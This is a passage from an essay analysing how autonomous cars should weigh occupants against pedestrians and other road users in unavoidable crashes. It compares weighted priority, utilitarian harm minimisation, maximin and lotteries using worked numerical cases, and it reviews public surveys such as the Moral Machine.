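The main moral argument for a finite weight comes from a dispute about consequentialism, the view that people must always do whatever has the best consequences overall. On that view, a person may give her own life and projects only the importance they have from an impartial standpoint. Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) proposed an "agent-centred prerogative" that permits each person to give her own interests proportionately more weight than other people's. Kagan's *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* restated this with a multiplier, M: a person may do what she prefers if the loss to others is no more than M times what she would lose by acting for the best. With M = 2, an occupant who could choose for herself would be permitted to stay in her lane in TUNNEL, because the loss to others (0.90) is less than twice her own (0.59),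 but not in GROUP.

The prerogative permits her to favour herself but doesn't require it, so she could still choose the wall. A car with k fixed at 2 would never choose the wall in TUNNEL, so it would need an adjustable setting to match the prerogative.

Scheffler did not claim to know the right multiplier, and he called the mathematical precision of his formula "wholly artificial". He also left open whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them.

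Ordinary judgements about charity suggest a very large M. As Kagan notes, most people think nobody is required to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. If losing $10,000 is a thousandth as bad for someone as dying, M must be at least 1,000 to permit them to refuse, and a car with that weight would send Berkey's bus over the cliff.

Kagan used the same example to attack the prerogative. The formula measures the size of a loss but not how it comes about, so a multiplier that lets someone keep $10,000 while a stranger dies would apparently also let her kill a rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Scheffler replied that a killer usually suffers in other ways, through guilt, fear, prison or ruined relationships. That reply is weaker for a passenger who does nothing at the moment of the crash. Scheffler also argued that a general practice of killing for personal gain would be disastrous, even if a single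 killing would not be. This second argument applies well to crash rules, because a maker installs the same rule in thousands of cars. If they all had a k above 5, they would endanger one another in TWO CARS just as strict cars do.

Scheffler's last suggestion was a "no-harm" version of the prerogative, which lets people favour themselves unless they do so by harming others when a better outcome is available. If staying in lane counts as harming the child, this version rules out any bias that would keep the car in its lane in TUNNEL.

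Woollard's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* supports a constraint of this kind. In her example, a self-driving car is taking a dying passenger to hospital down a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. If the car stops, the passenger dies, and if it continues, it kills the pedestrian. Woollard thinks the car must stop, although the exact constraint on it is unsettled because it may not be a moral agent. The break-even weight here is 1, so a car with any k above 1 would drive over the pedestrian. But the passenger is dying of earlier injuries, whereas in TUNNEL the car would itself injure the occupant by hitting the wall, so a constraint against doing harm applies less clearly there.

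The philosopher Jonathan Quong is more permissive. *The Scope of the Means Principle* explains his view that a person defending herself may sometimes harm someone who has not lost the right against being harmed, because she may give extra weight to her own interests. He limits how much extra weight she may give them and forbids her to use the victim as a means. His test is whether her act could succeed if the victim were absent. In TUNNEL it could, since the car would be safer on an empty road. A car that steered into a cyclist to cushion its impact with a wall would fail the test. Quong's view therefore offers some support for biased priority, but only if the occupant's permission transfers to the people who program the car.

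Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, start instead from what passengers expect. A passenger may see the car as her proxy and expect it to be partial to her, so Evans and colleagues treat her position as one relevant factor alongside everyone's welfare. This could justify a k above 1, but expectations depend partly on what makers promise, and a maker that advertised a high k and then justified it by its customers' expectations would be arguing in a circle. An engineer could not use any of these arguments to choose between 1.5 and 3, although several of them count against 1,000.

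### A multiplier or a limit

A constant multiplier gives the occupant extra weight even when she has little to lose. If an injury is a tenth as bad as death, a car with k = 6 would expose a pedestrian to a 0.50 risk of death to spare its occupant that injury. Many people who think a person may refuse to die for a stranger would not accept this.

Alternatively, the car could consider only manoeuvres that keep the outsiders' expected harm at or below a limit, say 0.5, and pick the one that is safest for its occupant. A designer could instead limit the occupant's risk to, say, 0.10, and have the car protect outsiders as well as it can within that limit.

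| Rule | TUNNEL | GROUP | TWO CARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant weight, k = 2 | Stays in lane | Swerves | Takes the shoulder |
| Outsiders' harm at most 0.5 | Swerves | Swerves | Holds course |
| Occupant's risk at most 0.10 | Stays in lane | Stays in lane | Takes the shoulder |

No constant weight k gives the same verdicts as either limit, because swerving in TUNNEL requires a k below 1.53 and holding course in TWO CARS requires a k above 5.

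Both limits have serious faults. Below the outsiders' limit, the car follows strict priority, and would accept a 0.49 risk to a pedestrian to reduce its occupant's risk by 0.001. Near the limit, a small error in an estimate can greatly increase someone's risk. If the child's risk in TUNNEL were 0.49, the car would stay in its lane, but an estimate of 0.51 would make it swerve and raise its occupant's risk from 0.01 to 0.60. A constant weight also has a switching point, but the two weighted totals are equal there, so a small error matters less. Under the limit on the occupant's risk, the car in GROUP would stay in its lane however many pedestrians were in front of it.

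Evans and colleagues describe a version of each limit. Their theory gives every road user a "valence", a ranking that might reflect how vulnerable that kind of road user is. A "threshold egoist" car protects its passenger unless someone with a higher valence faces severe harm. A "risk-averse altruist" car protects the person with the highest valence unless its passenger faces severe harm. They count harm as severe above a change in speed of about 25 km/h for a pedestrian and 28 km/h for a car occupant in a frontal collision. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h must hit either a child with a high valence or a wall. Both impacts exceed these thresholds, so, taken literally, the egoist rule spares the child and the altruist rule spares the passenger.

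They also refuse to add up different people's claims. If a car compared its occupant with one outsider at a time, the break-even weight would still be 1.53 in TUNNEL but only 1.02 in GROUP, where each pedestrian's risk is lower than the child's. A car with k = 1.2 would then hit the wall to save one child but not to save five pedestrians. That result is hard to defend, which is a good reason to keep adding up claims.

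A better compromise would let the occupant's weight rise with what she stands to lose. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* proposes a prerogative of this general kind, in which the extra weight, unlike in Scheffler's, is not proportional. A car might use a weight of 1 for the first 0.10 of added risk and 7 for the rest. It would take the shoulder in TWO CARS and stay in its lane in TUNNEL and GROUP, but a sixth pedestrian would make it swerve. However, ten crashes that each add 0.05 to an occupant's risk cause as many expected deaths as one crash that adds 0.50. An occupant may care whether a crash adds a small risk or a large one, but a maker responsible for the whole fleet has less reason to.

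### Weighting outsiders more heavily

Harm minimisation already protects the outsiders in TUNNEL, GROUP and TWO CARS, so a k below 1 would not change what the car does in those cases. But if the child's risk in TUNNEL were only 0.40, the break-even weight would be 0.68, so a car that weights everyone equally would stay in its lane and one with k = 0.5 would hit the wall.

One argument for such a bias is that the occupant gets a journey in return for the danger, while a pedestrian may get nothing. But pedestrians benefit from deliveries, buses and ambulances, and many ride in cars on other days. The occupant may also be a child who did not choose the trip.

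A stronger argument is that the occupant brings the dangerous machine. Berkey thinks this may make it wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian, even when that is the only way to protect several occupants. If anyone not spared would die, sparing one pedestrian rather than two occupants requires a k below 0.5, and sparing her rather than five requires a k below 0.2. No fixed positive k would spare her however many occupants were at risk, so his judgement may reflect a constraint against harming her rather than a weight. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen bases the case for burdening users on responsibility.

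Occupants are also better protected. The Zócalo article reports that 80 per cent of motorcycle crashes injure or kill a rider, while 20 per cent of passenger car crashes injure or kill an occupant. This is a good reason to direct a crash towards the car, but the probabilities in the formula already account for this difference, so a higher weight for riders would count their vulnerability twice. The extra weight would need a separate reason, such as compensating riders for the greater danger they face on every trip.

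A high weight in the formula does not protect a cyclist whom the car's sensors miss. Some proposals would have cyclists carry electronic devices so that autonomous cars can detect them. Borenstein and colleagues point out that this would make cyclists responsible for a weakness in the cars, a burden the formula does not count. If designers came to rely on the devices, cyclists who forgot theirs or could not afford one might be in more danger than before.

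These arguments mostly concern people on foot or on cycles. People in another car also gain from their trip, bring a heavy machine onto the road and have a steel shell around them. A designer who accepted the arguments could give pedestrians a weight of 2 and leave both drivers in TWO CARS with a weight of 1.

### Sharing the road with human drivers

Berkey argues against favouring occupants during the period when autonomous and human-driven cars share the road. His principle of Fair Risk Distribution requires risk to be spread equally unless there is a compelling moral reason not to. Reducing total harm is such a reason, so the principle never requires makers to endanger some people merely to equalise risk.

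TWO CARS shows how a bias could divide the risk. Suppose that car A is always autonomous, car B always has a human driver, and TWO CARS is as common as its mirror image, in which A must either leave its own occupant with a 0.20 risk or put a 0.05 risk on B's driver. If A minimises harm, each person's average risk is 0.025. If A uses k = 6, its occupant's average risk falls to 0.005 and the human driver's rises to 0.125. Using k = 2 gives the same result as minimising harm. Berkey's principle therefore counts heavily against large weights, but a small one may do little harm.

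Berkey asks what people would think if a bias like this showed up in the accident figures. He imagines that autonomous cars have 70 per cent fewer accidents than human-driven ones, and that in crashes between the two, people in human-driven cars die five times as often. The average autonomous rider has a six-figure income, while the average person in a human-driven car earns less than the median. He thinks the unequal deaths would be objectionable even without the difference in income, if makers could have avoided them without increasing the total harm.

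A defender of biased cars might argue that nobody has a complaint, because even these cars would make human drivers safer than they are today. Berkey agrees that biased cars would be better than no autonomous cars, but doubts that these are the only choices, since makers could tell buyers how much safer even an unbiased car would make them. If that did not persuade buyers, a modest bias might save more lives by speeding up adoption than it would lose in crashes. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) examines this trade-off with an economic model.

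Berkey would still allow riders some priority once everyone could afford an autonomous car. Bhargava and Berkey (2016) go further in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, arguing that under certain conditions driving a standard car would become as impermissible as driving drunk.

The weakest part of Berkey's position is the duty not to be the first firm to sell biased cars. If the weight is adjustable, it is unclear when a firm has broken this rule. One maker could sell cars with k = 1.2 and a competitor could respond with 1.5, without either clearly being the first to sell biased cars. Berkey would prefer a law requiring all makers to at least roughly minimise harm, and a law could set a maximum k.

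### When two biased cars meet

The same imbalance can arise between two autonomous cars. If cars with k = 2 and k = 6 meet in TWO CARS, the k = 6 car holds course when it has the choice, as a strict car would, and the k = 2 car takes the shoulder, as a harm-minimising car would. Each driver therefore has a reason to choose a k above 5, which recreates the prisoner's dilemma between strict cars.

When both cars have a choice, bias can also make their choices conflict. Suppose they approach each other on a narrow road and one of them must leave it. If A leaves, its occupant has a 0.20 risk of death. If B leaves, its occupant has a 0.15 risk. A car that stays on the road is safe if the other leaves, but if neither leaves, each occupant has a 0.50 risk. Two cars that minimise harm would both select B to leave. But if B's k is above 1.33, B's software ranks A's leaving as the better outcome, while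 A's software still ranks B's leaving as better. If both cars have k = 2 and each holds course because it predicts that the other will leave, the expected number of deaths is 1.00 instead of 0.15.

Game theorists call this situation chicken. The advantage goes to the car that first shows convincingly that it will not move, rather than to the car with the higher weight, because even a car with k = 6 would do better to leave if the other were certain to stay. Cars could avoid the collision by exchanging messages, but biased cars would still need a rule for choosing between their rankings. Cars that weighted everyone equally would only have to agree on the risks, because they would already share a ranking.

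## Utilitarian harm minimisation

Harm minimisation sets every weight in the formula to 1, so the car performs the manoeuvre with the lowest total expected harm, O(a) + U(a). The rule is utilitarian because it ranks manoeuvres only by their consequences, adds up the consequences for different people, and gives an injury the same weight whoever suffers it.

| Case | Total for each manoeuvre | What the car does |
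|---|---|---|
| TUNNEL | Stay in lane 0.91, swerve 0.60 | Swerves into the wall |
| GROUP | Stay in lane 3.01, swerve 0.60 | Swerves |
| TWO CARS | Hold course 0.21, take the shoulder 0.05 | Takes the shoulder |
| HELMETS | Helmeted rider 0.30, unhelmeted rider 0.50 | Hits the helmeted rider |
| RUNNERS | Stay in lane 2.40, swerve 0.80 | Hits the person on the pavement |

The harm-minimising car prevents 0.31 expected deaths in TUNNEL, 2.41 in GROUP and 0.16 in TWO CARS, compared with a strict car. Its choices in HELMETS and RUNNERS are harder to accept, because the sum leaves out who took precautions, who created the danger and who was standing somewhere safe.

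### What to count as harm

The five cases count only deaths. A designer has to decide what the severity term in the formula measures, and that decision can reverse a verdict even when every weight is 1. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* distinguishes three utilitarian principles a car could follow. "Classical" utilitarianism minimises the number of human lives lost, "hedonistic" utilitarianism maximises years of human life, and "sentient" utilitarianism counts the lives of all sentient beings equally.

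Suppose the occupant in GROUP has 40 years left to live and the pedestrians are five care-home residents with five years each. A car programmed to minimise expected deaths still swerves. Staying in lane loses an expected 3.00 × 5 + 0.01 × 40 = 15.4 life-years and swerving loses 0.60 × 40 = 24, so a car programmed to minimise lost life-years stays in lane and hits all five pedestrians. Minimising lost life-years in effect gives young people more weight than old people, which some legal rules forbid.

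It would also require a lot of personal data. Derek Leben, the philosopher whose collision algorithm Keeling criticised, accepts that a designer could include quality-adjusted life years, the measure that health services use to compare treatments. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) points out that the car would need everyone's score before the crash. A state might have to make people carry devices that broadcast their scores, which would have obvious social drawbacks.

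Under the sentient version, if a deer replaces the child in TUNNEL, the totals stay the same and the car drives its occupant into the wall. Such cases would not be rare, because collisions with wildlife are common. Few people would ride in such a car, and a designer who wanted to count animals would probably give them much less weight than people.

Harm minimisation also has to weigh injuries against deaths. Suppose that taking the shoulder in TWO CARS carries an additional 0.80 chance of breaking the occupant's leg. If a broken leg is *s* times as bad as a death, taking the shoulder scores 0.05 + 0.80*s* and holding course scores 0.21. The car takes the shoulder if *s* is below 0.20, that is, if a death is more than five times as bad as a broken leg. Almost everyone would agree that it is. If the injury were permanent paralysis, reasonable people could put *s* on either side of 0.20, so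 they could apply the same rule and reach different answers.

### The argument from ignorance

The simplest argument for harm minimisation is that fewer people die. But a buyer may still wonder why she should accept a car that could kill her to save strangers. In 2017 Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller gave an answer based on her own interests. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Hübner and White, 2018) reconstructs and criticises their answer.

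Gogoll and Müller start from the prisoner's dilemma between strict and harm-minimising cars. Even drivers who would happily minimise harm if others did too gradually switch to protecting themselves, because they refuse to let selfish drivers exploit them. Gogoll and Müller therefore want a single compulsory setting, and they work out what it should be in four steps:

1. Nobody knows which position she will occupy in a future crash.
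2. She should therefore treat every position as equally likely.
3. A rational, self-interested person wants the rule that gives her the lowest expected harm.
4. If every position is equally likely, her expected harm is the total expected harm divided by the number of positions. The rule with the lowest total is therefore the best one for her.

In GROUP, six people are at risk. Someone equally likely to be any of them has a 0.50 risk of death if the car stays in its lane (3.01 divided by 6) and a 0.10 risk if it swerves. She would choose the swerve even if she cared only about her own survival.

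Hübner and White note that the economist John Harsanyi had used the same reasoning in 1953 to decide how a just society should distribute its resources. If a person has a 1/N chance of occupying each of N positions, and position *i* has utility Uᵢ, her expected utility is Σᵢ (1/N × Uᵢ). This equals the society's average utility, so maximising her expected utility also maximises the average. Harsanyi imposed ignorance of one's own position as a moral condition, to make the choice fair, whereas Gogoll and Müller treat that ignorance as a fact about traffic.

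As a factual claim, this is only roughly true. People don't know which crash they will be in, but they do know whether they own a car and how much they walk. In TUNNEL, someone who expected to be the occupant in more than about 60 per cent of such crashes would be safer if the car stayed in its lane. A commuter who drives everywhere may exceed that figure, while a child who walks to school is far below it. Gogoll and Müller could reply that the commuter ought to choose as if she did not know her driving habits. This would repair the argument, but the argument would no longer rest only on her self-interest.

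Even the moral version of the assumption is disputed. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* criticises the philosopher Lara Buchak for adopting Harsanyi's idea that people choosing principles of distribution should act as if they had an equal chance of literally being anyone. It calls the assumption untenable for choosing between principles of social justice. The choice of a crash rule is narrower, and the assumption at least resembles the actual situation of people who both drive and walk.

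Someone who later dies because of the rule might complain that it was never in her interest. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2015), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, answer a similar complaint about introducing autonomous cars at all. They hold that whether a decision is in a person's interest depends on the risks at the time it is made. If flying from Egypt to South Africa is safer than sailing, a friend who recommends the plane gives good advice even if the plane crashes. This reply works for a person whose risk the rule lowered, but not for the commuter, whose risk it raised from the start.

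The argument may also support a different policy from the one Gogoll and Müller wanted. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* agrees that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose whatever saves the most lives, but suggests that this could mean letting buyers choose the setting. If a compulsory rule put people off buying safer cars, it might cause more deaths than it prevented. That would be a utilitarian objection to imposing harm minimisation by law.

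### Bystanders

Hübner and White's main objection is that the argument from ignorance would also justify killing people for their organs. In 1975 John Harris described a "survival lottery". Whenever one healthy person's organs could save two or more patients, a computer picks someone at random, and doctors kill that person and transplant the organs. Each member is more likely to receive an organ than to die as a donor, so a self-interested person who does not know her future should join. Most people still think the scheme is monstrous. If ignorance and self-interest cannot justify the lottery, they cannot by themselves justify driving into a roadside café to save more people on the road.

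Gogoll and Müller saw part of the difficulty and left open, in a footnote, whether to count harm to pedestrians or only harm to motorists. Hübner and White reply that the argument gives no principled way to leave anyone out, since a person who doesn't know her future could turn out to be a bystander too.

They propose keeping harm minimisation for people already involved in a crash and giving special protection to people who are not. They offer two ways to distinguish these groups, one based on rights and the other on claims.

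The rights version comes from Philippa Foot. She compared a doctor who withholds a large dose of a scarce drug from one patient, because it could save five others, with a doctor who kills one patient to give his organs to five. Only the second doctor violates a right not to be harmed, which normally outranks other people's right to be helped, however many they are. On this version, an uninvolved person is one who would be unaffected if the car took no action.

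The claims version comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who imagined a mayor deciding whether to divert a trolley from five railway workers towards one picnicker. The workers have been warned and receive extra pay for the risk. The mayor invited the picnicker and assured her the spot was safe. Thomson thought the picnicker's claim against the mayor was stronger than the workers' and that he should let the five die. In this version, a person is uninvolved if she can reasonably expect to be safe where she is, has not chosen to enter traffic and does not benefit from it.

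Both versions protect the person on the pavement in RUNNERS, so the car stays in its lane and expected deaths rise from 0.80 to 2.40. This verdict doesn't depend on the runners' recklessness, which would be a separate reason for sparing the bystander. If the three had been crossing at a green light, the rights version would still forbid the swerve. The claims version probably would too, because the three had entered the road, although people on a crossing also have some right to expect safety.

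The two versions disagree about a car that is already mounting a pavement. Suppose a car skids on ice towards a woman at a bus stop. She has a 0.80 risk of death unless the car steers back onto the road, which would expose a cyclist to a 0.40 risk. The rights version treats the woman as involved, because inaction would probably kill her, and the cyclist as uninvolved, so the car must hit the woman. The claims version treats the woman as uninvolved and the cyclist as having accepted the hazards of traffic, so the car must steer back, as it would under harm minimisation. The rights version protects the wrong person here. It also depends on what counts as inaction, which is unclear for a car in a bend, because the car would leave the road if it stopped steering.

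Taken literally, the rights version protects even the occupant in TUNNEL and GROUP. She would be almost unharmed if the car stayed in its lane, so steering her into the wall would injure one person to help others. Hübner and White's examples are people in neighbouring lanes, on pavements and in buildings, but their definition also covers her. The claims version treats the occupant as involved because she chose to travel by car, so it does not change harm minimisation's verdict in GROUP. A small child in the road is a harder case, because it is doubtful that the child chose to accept any risk.

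Foot herself might have rejected the rights version for cars. In her original trolley case, the driver decides, and he will kill someone whichever track he takes. He has a duty not to injure the five and the same duty to the one, so he should minimise the harm. A car also injures whomever it hits. Hübner and White answer that a software designer is more like a bystander at a switch than like a driver. This seems doubtful, because a designer helps put the car on the road, whereas a bystander has nothing to do with the trolley.

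The claims version is therefore better, although Hübner and White do not choose between the two. They also argue for protecting bystanders on practical grounds, since a car that never enters certain areas is easier for other drivers to predict than one that weighs every option, and its behaviour depends less on uncertain estimates. They add that the pictures used in debates and surveys usually place every possible victim on the road, so public support for saving more lives may not extend to hitting people in cafés.

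It is less clear that the protection should be absolute. An absolute ban would stop a car from clipping a nearly empty pavement to save five people in the road, even if the risk to someone on the pavement were only 0.001. A finite weight for bystanders would avoid this result. In RUNNERS, the break-even weight for the person on the pavement is 3. With a weight of 4, the car would stay in its lane if there were three runners ahead but swerve if there were five. Anyone who thinks rights hold regardless of numbers would reject a finite weight, just as they would reject a survival lottery that had to save five patients instead of two.

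### Small harms and large ones

A car that adds up harms may injure one person badly to spare many people a small loss. In an example from Kauppinen, a driver must choose between permanently damaging a cyclist's arm and causing a rock slide that destroys a thousand parked cars without hurting anyone. The two outcomes are equally probable. If the arm injury has a severity of 0.1 and the loss of each car 0.001, the thousand cars add up to 1, so a harm-minimising car hits the cyclist. Kauppinen thinks the driver should cause the rock slide.

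A designer could avoid this result by leaving property out of the harm measure, but minor injuries would create the same problem. If the rocks bruised a thousand people and each bruise had a severity of 0.001, the totals would be the same as before.

Kauppinen's principle "Minimize Relevant Harms", inspired by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, holds that, other things being equal, the car should minimise the sum of the expected harms that are morally relevant. A harm is relevant only if it gives someone a claim strong enough compared with competing claims. The owner of a parked car has too weak a claim to compete with a cyclist's claim to the use of his arm, so even a million such owners' claims would not outweigh his. But if a driver must run over either one innocent person or three, all four have equally strong claims, and Kauppinen agrees that she should steer towards the one.

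Every harm in the five cases is a death, so this principle would probably give the same verdicts as harm minimisation if nobody were at fault. Kauppinen would reject the verdict in RUNNERS because the runners are responsible for the danger.

The principle is harder to apply to risks. Suppose a car must expose either one pedestrian to a 0.40 risk of death or each of 50 bus passengers to a 0.01 risk. The expected deaths are 0.40 and 0.50. A 0.01 risk looks small beside a 0.40 risk, and if that makes the passengers' claims irrelevant, the car should endanger the bus. Over a hundred such crashes, about 50 people would die under that policy instead of 40. If relevance depends only on how bad the injury would be, the passengers' claims count in full and the car should endanger the pedestrian.

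Kauppinen leaves such comparisons to judgement. For a maker with a large fleet, it makes more sense to base relevance on the severity of the injury, because over many crashes small risks of death eventually kill people, while minor injuries such as bruises stay minor.

### Protecting the worst-off person

Harsanyi assumed that a person who could turn out to be anyone in society would try to improve her average prospects. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, thought she would guard against ending up in the worst position. In his theory of justice, people choose the terms of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be, and prefer the terms that do most for the worst-off. This is called the maximin rule because it maximises the minimum. Leben applies the rule to crashes, using each person's probability of survival.

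Philosophical Disquisitions gives an example with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car brakes in its lane, each pedestrian has a 0.05 chance of survival and the passenger 0.99. If it swerves into a wall, each pedestrian has a 0.99 chance and the passenger 0.01. Leben's procedure selects the action with the higher minimum survival chance, which is braking, at 0.05 compared with 0.01 for swerving. The car therefore brakes and hits the four pedestrians, with 3.81 expected deaths compared with 1.03 for swerving.

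If the lowest chances are equal, the car compares the next lowest, and it chooses at random only if it finds no difference. Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, calls this procedure leximin and sets aside one tied value at a time, so the number of people harmed matters when the harms are equal. If the pedestrians' chance were also 0.01, the car would set aside one 0.01 from each action. The next lowest chance would then be 0.01 for braking and 0.99 for swerving, so the car would swerve. A difference of 0.04 in the pedestrians' chances therefore decides whether the car hits four people or one.

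Leximin gives the same verdicts as harm minimisation in all five numbered cases, but in GROUP and RUNNERS it does so only because the highest risks happen to be exactly equal. If each pedestrian's risk in GROUP were 0.59 instead of 0.60, a car using leximin would stay in its lane, and the expected deaths would be 2.96 instead of 0.60. It would stay in its lane even if there were 500 pedestrians. No sensor can estimate a person's chance of survival precisely enough to distinguish a risk of 0.59 from one of 0.60.

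Leben has replied that people who truly did not know who they would be might favour maximin, and that any moral rule gives some counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. The second point is fair, but it is an equally good defence of every other rule. His book defends maximin more generally, treating morality as a solution to the problem of getting self-interested beings to cooperate and arguing that maximin solves it best. But cooperation requires each person to have a reason to accept the rule, and someone who might be any of the five people in the example has little reason to accept one that kills nearly four of them.

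Keeling objects to how Leben applies Rawls's theory. Survival is what Rawls called a primary good, something people want whatever else they want, but it is not obvious that a probability of survival is one. The people behind Leben's veil of ignorance are choosing between gambles. This is a serious difficulty for maximin, because someone may die whether the car brakes or swerves. If maximin were applied to outcomes instead of probabilities, the worst outcome would be death in both cases, and the rule would give no reason to prefer either.

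Keeling also draws on the Archimedean property, a standard assumption in the theory of rational choice. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, she should also prefer A with a sufficiently small chance of C to the certainty of B. Most people accept this in practice when they drive to a restaurant instead of eating at home, although the trip carries a tiny extra risk of death. A person who considered only the worst possible outcome would refuse the trip, however small the risk. If people behind the veil are willing to travel by car at all, they seem to have little reason to be so cautious about crashes.

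A designer could give the worst-off person some priority without making it absolute. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) combines this priority with the aim of lowering total risk. In a simple version, the car would minimise total expected deaths plus λ times the highest individual risk. In the example with four pedestrians, it would brake only if λ were above about 70. With any moderate value, it would swerve, and small differences between the highest risks would no longer determine its choice.

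### Lotteries

Leben's procedure would give a different answer if the car could choose at random between braking and swerving. If it braked with a probability of 0.51, everyone's overall chance of survival would be about 0.51, much higher than the pedestrians' 0.05 if the car always braked, so maximin would favour the lottery over either action. Leben allows a random choice only to break complete ties, but some philosophers think a lottery is the fair way to decide who lives.

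John Taurek argued in 1977 that someone who can save either two strangers or one should flip a coin. Bradley's *Saving People and Flipping Coins* traces this to a principle that each person should have the greatest chance of survival compatible with everyone else having the same chance. A weighted lottery instead gives a larger group a better chance. If each of the five people in the example receives one ticket, the car has a four-fifths chance of swerving and a one-fifth chance of braking. Weighted lotteries have had fewer supporters than coin flips or saving the greater number, but Saunders's *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases* (2009) argues that the main objections to their fairness fail.

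In *Recognize Everyone's Interests*, Scharding (2020) compares four algorithms for autonomous cars: "kill fewer people", "protect passengers", "equal concern for survival" and "recognize everyone's interests". Scharding argues that killing a smaller group to avoid killing a larger one, on the basis of numbers alone, disrespects the humanity of the people in the smaller group. Scharding defends "recognize everyone's interests", which will probably kill fewer people, but not because of numbers alone. A weighted lottery has this property, since it usually favours the larger group but leaves the smaller one a chance. "Equal concern for survival" corresponds most naturally to an equal lottery.

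| Rule | Probability that the car brakes | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill fewer people | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Weighted lottery | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 1.59 |
| Equal lottery | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 2.45 |
| Protect passengers | 1 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 3.81 |
| Leben's maximin | 1 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 3.81 |

The weighted lottery raises the passenger's chance of survival from 0.01 to 0.21 but adds 0.56 expected deaths. Whether this is worth it depends on whether harm minimisation disrespects her. A utilitarian would say it does not, because her death counts as much as each pedestrian's and she loses only because there are four of them. The fourth pedestrian would have a similar complaint if the car ignored his death after counting the other three.

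Also, if luck determined who was in the car and who was in the road, then in a sense everyone already had a fair chance before the crash, and a second draw by the software would only add deaths. This reply is weaker for people who usually travel alone. A cyclist who rides alone will be in the smaller group in most crashes that involve her, and harm minimisation will put her at a disadvantage each time. Unlike equal weights, a lottery would give her some chance of being spared in those crashes. But it would also make the car's behaviour harder to predict, and a pedestrian who could not tell which way the car was about to turn might step into its path.

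## What the public approves, what buyers want and who should choose

A crash rule can save lives only in cars that people are willing to ride in. Even if harm minimisation is the morally best rule, people might approve of it and still refuse to buy a car that follows it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, found this pattern in six online surveys run between June and November 2015. They recruited US residents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, paid them 25 cents each, and excluded the roughly 10 per cent who failed an attention check.

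### The surveys of 2015

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76 per cent said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23 per cent approved when one pedestrian was at stake, and approval rose with the number |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each kind of car, if a relative rides with you? | Median 50 for a car that protects its passengers, 19 for one that minimises casualties |
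| 4 | 267 | How would you divide 100 points among several crash rules? | Killing the passenger to save ten received a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average agreement was below the midpoint of a 100-point scale in every version |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a car with and without such regulation? | Median 59 without it, 21 with it |

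Every death in these scenarios was certain, so sacrificing one passenger to save ten pedestrians breaks even at k = 10. People who approved of it rejected strict occupant priority and any k above 10. A harm-minimising car is indifferent between one passenger and one pedestrian, so someone who wanted equal weights could also have answered no, and the 23 per cent figure does not establish support for favouring the occupant. Approval was already strong when five lives were at stake. The majority's moral view is therefore compatible with both harm minimisation and a moderate bias such as k = 2.

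In the third survey, people still rated the sacrifice as moral when they imagined a relative in the car, but their median likelihood of buying such a car was only 19. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which people want everyone else's car to minimise casualties and their own car to protect them. The same temptation produces the prisoner's dilemma between strict cars. The usual remedy is a law that binds everyone, but respondents opposed such a law and said they would be much less likely to buy a car that it covered. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation may be both necessary and counterproductive, because delaying a safer technology could cause more deaths than the better crash rule would prevent.

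That conclusion depends on how stated intentions translate into sales, which the surveys could not measure. The medians of 59 and 21 are ratings on a scale, so they do not mean that sales would fall by two-thirds. Respondents did not have to pay for a car or give one up. They pictured a crash in which the car would certainly kill them, while a real buyer would face a tiny chance of ever being in one. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the issue was very new to the public and that the opinions they recorded might not last.

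Gill (2021) argues in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* that such cases matter to adoption. A rare but vivid danger can indeed influence buyers more than its probability warrants. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) describe their earlier work in *The Science Fiction Science Method* as an experiment on a technology that did not yet exist, and acknowledge that people have trouble predicting their own feelings even about situations they know well. Some researchers now put participants in virtual reality, which the review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* expects to give engineers more reliable data. This may improve judgements about the crash, but it does not involve a real purchase.

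### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of crash preferences came from the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors pictures of a car with failed brakes and asked whom it should kill. *Your (future) car's moral compass* (Awad) reports that more than four million people visited the site between June 2016 and December 2017. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of their decisions from 233 countries and territories.

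In each session, a visitor judged 13 crashes by choosing whether the car should stay on course or swerve. The site varied nine factors: whether the potential victims were humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, many or few, male or female, young or old, fit or unfit, of high or low status, and crossing legally or jaywalking, and whether sparing them required the car to swerve. Awad and colleagues estimated how much each factor changed the probability that visitors would spare a character, averaging over everything else in the scenario. Being young rather than old, for example, raised that probability by 0.49.

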